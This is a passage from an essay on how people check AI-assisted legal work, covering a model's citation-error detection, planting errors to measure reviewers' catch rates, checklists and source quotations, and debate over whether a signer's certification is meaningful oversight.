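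A second model can replace a second person in catching some errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take many steps, caught 84.4% of the errors (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct, or roughly three false alarms for every two errors it caught.

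If every error in a draft were a bad citation, and the model missed different ones from the lawyer, adding such a check would reduce the remaining errors from 0.6 to about 0.09. This estimate also assumes that the lawyer investigates every flag, but a lawyer may start to dismiss flags after several false alarms in a row. The whole process would then catch a smaller share of errors, even though the model still flagged the same share. Subtler errors were the hardest for all five models that Liu and colleagues tested. Newer models will probably raise fewer false alarms.

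### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can estimate its own catch rate by planting errors in some drafts without telling the reviewers which ones. If a reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted errors, the best estimate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the range to between 60% and 79%.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the same reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors and finds 14 real ones, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors, so about six remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Obvious errors, such as a nonsense word in place of "landlord", would inflate the catch rate and make the estimate too low. A good set would include errors that real drafters have made, such as a profit share placed one paragraph too early, a termination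 statement with another loan's file number, or a missing exception.

In a small test of this kind, five law students were willing to certify the Catala code without having noticed its reversed comparison. To find out how much bad AI advice itself harms people's judgement, researchers also need a comparison group. In the medical trial *Trust or Verify?*, some doctors received advice with errors planted in a subset of cases, while the others received advice without planted errors.

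The danger of planting errors to test reviewers is that one stays in the document and someone signs it. The person running the test should plant errors only in a copy, keep a list of them and compare the final version with the untouched original before anyone signs. Planted errors measure how careful reviewers are, but no legal experiment has yet tested whether planting them regularly also makes reviewers more careful. It may, because errors would no longer be rare.

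Checklists have some indirect support. The unaided students in the Los Angeles experiment caught 8 of the 11 most serious defects, whereas the court had rejected none of the six requests in which the researchers found such defects. Worledge and colleagues think the study's explicit list of requirements may have helped, since the court's standard procedure does not include one. But the students also had more than twice as long per case, had just been trained and knew they were being studied, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the list.

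The evidence for checking against source records is better. The AI assistant showed each student the exact passages behind its recommendation, and the largest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% for the balance owed, 48% for the address and 47% for the last payment date. A student can confirm a quoted date far more quickly than they can find it themselves. Earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues also found that people rely less on wrong advice when it comes with evidence they can check than when it comes with an explanation of the model's reasoning.

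However, the experiment did not test the assistant without quotations, so it measured only the combined effect of the recommendations and quotations. Quotations also help less when the problem is missing information. When checking whether every later owner of the debt was named and proved, students caught three of six defects with or without the assistant. A quotation can prove that one company sold a debt to another, but to notice that an earlier sale is missing, the reader must work out the whole chain of sales.

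### What a signature is for

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because human oversight seems to answer the objection that the tools make mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the employee who approved it.

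Legal AI offers some support for this argument. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) studied the AI rules of the New York court system, where he works. Since June 2026, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule that requires everyone who files AI-assisted papers, including people without lawyers, to "carefully review" them, and treats a signature as certification that they did so. Williams says that how much to check should depend on how often a tool fails, how serious its failures are and how likely someone is to notice them. He found no adequate evidence on any of the three for legal work. A state bar committee questioned whether lawyers could supervise tools they do not understand, but still advised them to vet the tools' reliability.

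He also cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much verification that tool and task needed. A regulator who looked only at the policy would have thought the firm was well protected.

Supporters of sign-off can reply that a signature is useful even if the signer misses every error. As Williams puts it, certifying a filing means accepting personal responsibility for it, whatever the tool produced. In *Leiske*, for example, the lawyer who signed could not shift the blame to the people he had left the checking to. Someone who expects to face the consequences has a reason to choose a better tool and leave time to check its work. Without a named signer, the lawyer, the firm and the vendor could each blame the others.

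This reply is strongest where the signer controls the work and can pay for the damage. An insured law firm usually meets both conditions, but a tenant who used a free chatbot to answer an eviction claim does not. Judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so signing them puts little financial pressure on a judge. Holding someone responsible afterwards also does not put a lost security interest back on the register or restore months of someone's life.

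Green and his critics are partly addressing different claims. A signature can be a good way to assign responsibility for errors but poor evidence that the text has none, and rules go wrong when they use it for both purposes. New York's model rule could keep the signer responsible and also specify which checks the signer must make.

Green would go further and require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would also have a chance to reject the plan. This would delay some useful tools, including ones that are more accurate than the overworked staff they would assist. But the Los Angeles study suggests that gathering this evidence need not take long, since each student's session lasted four hours. The next test should use the court's own staff and give them the four minutes per case they have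 in practice.
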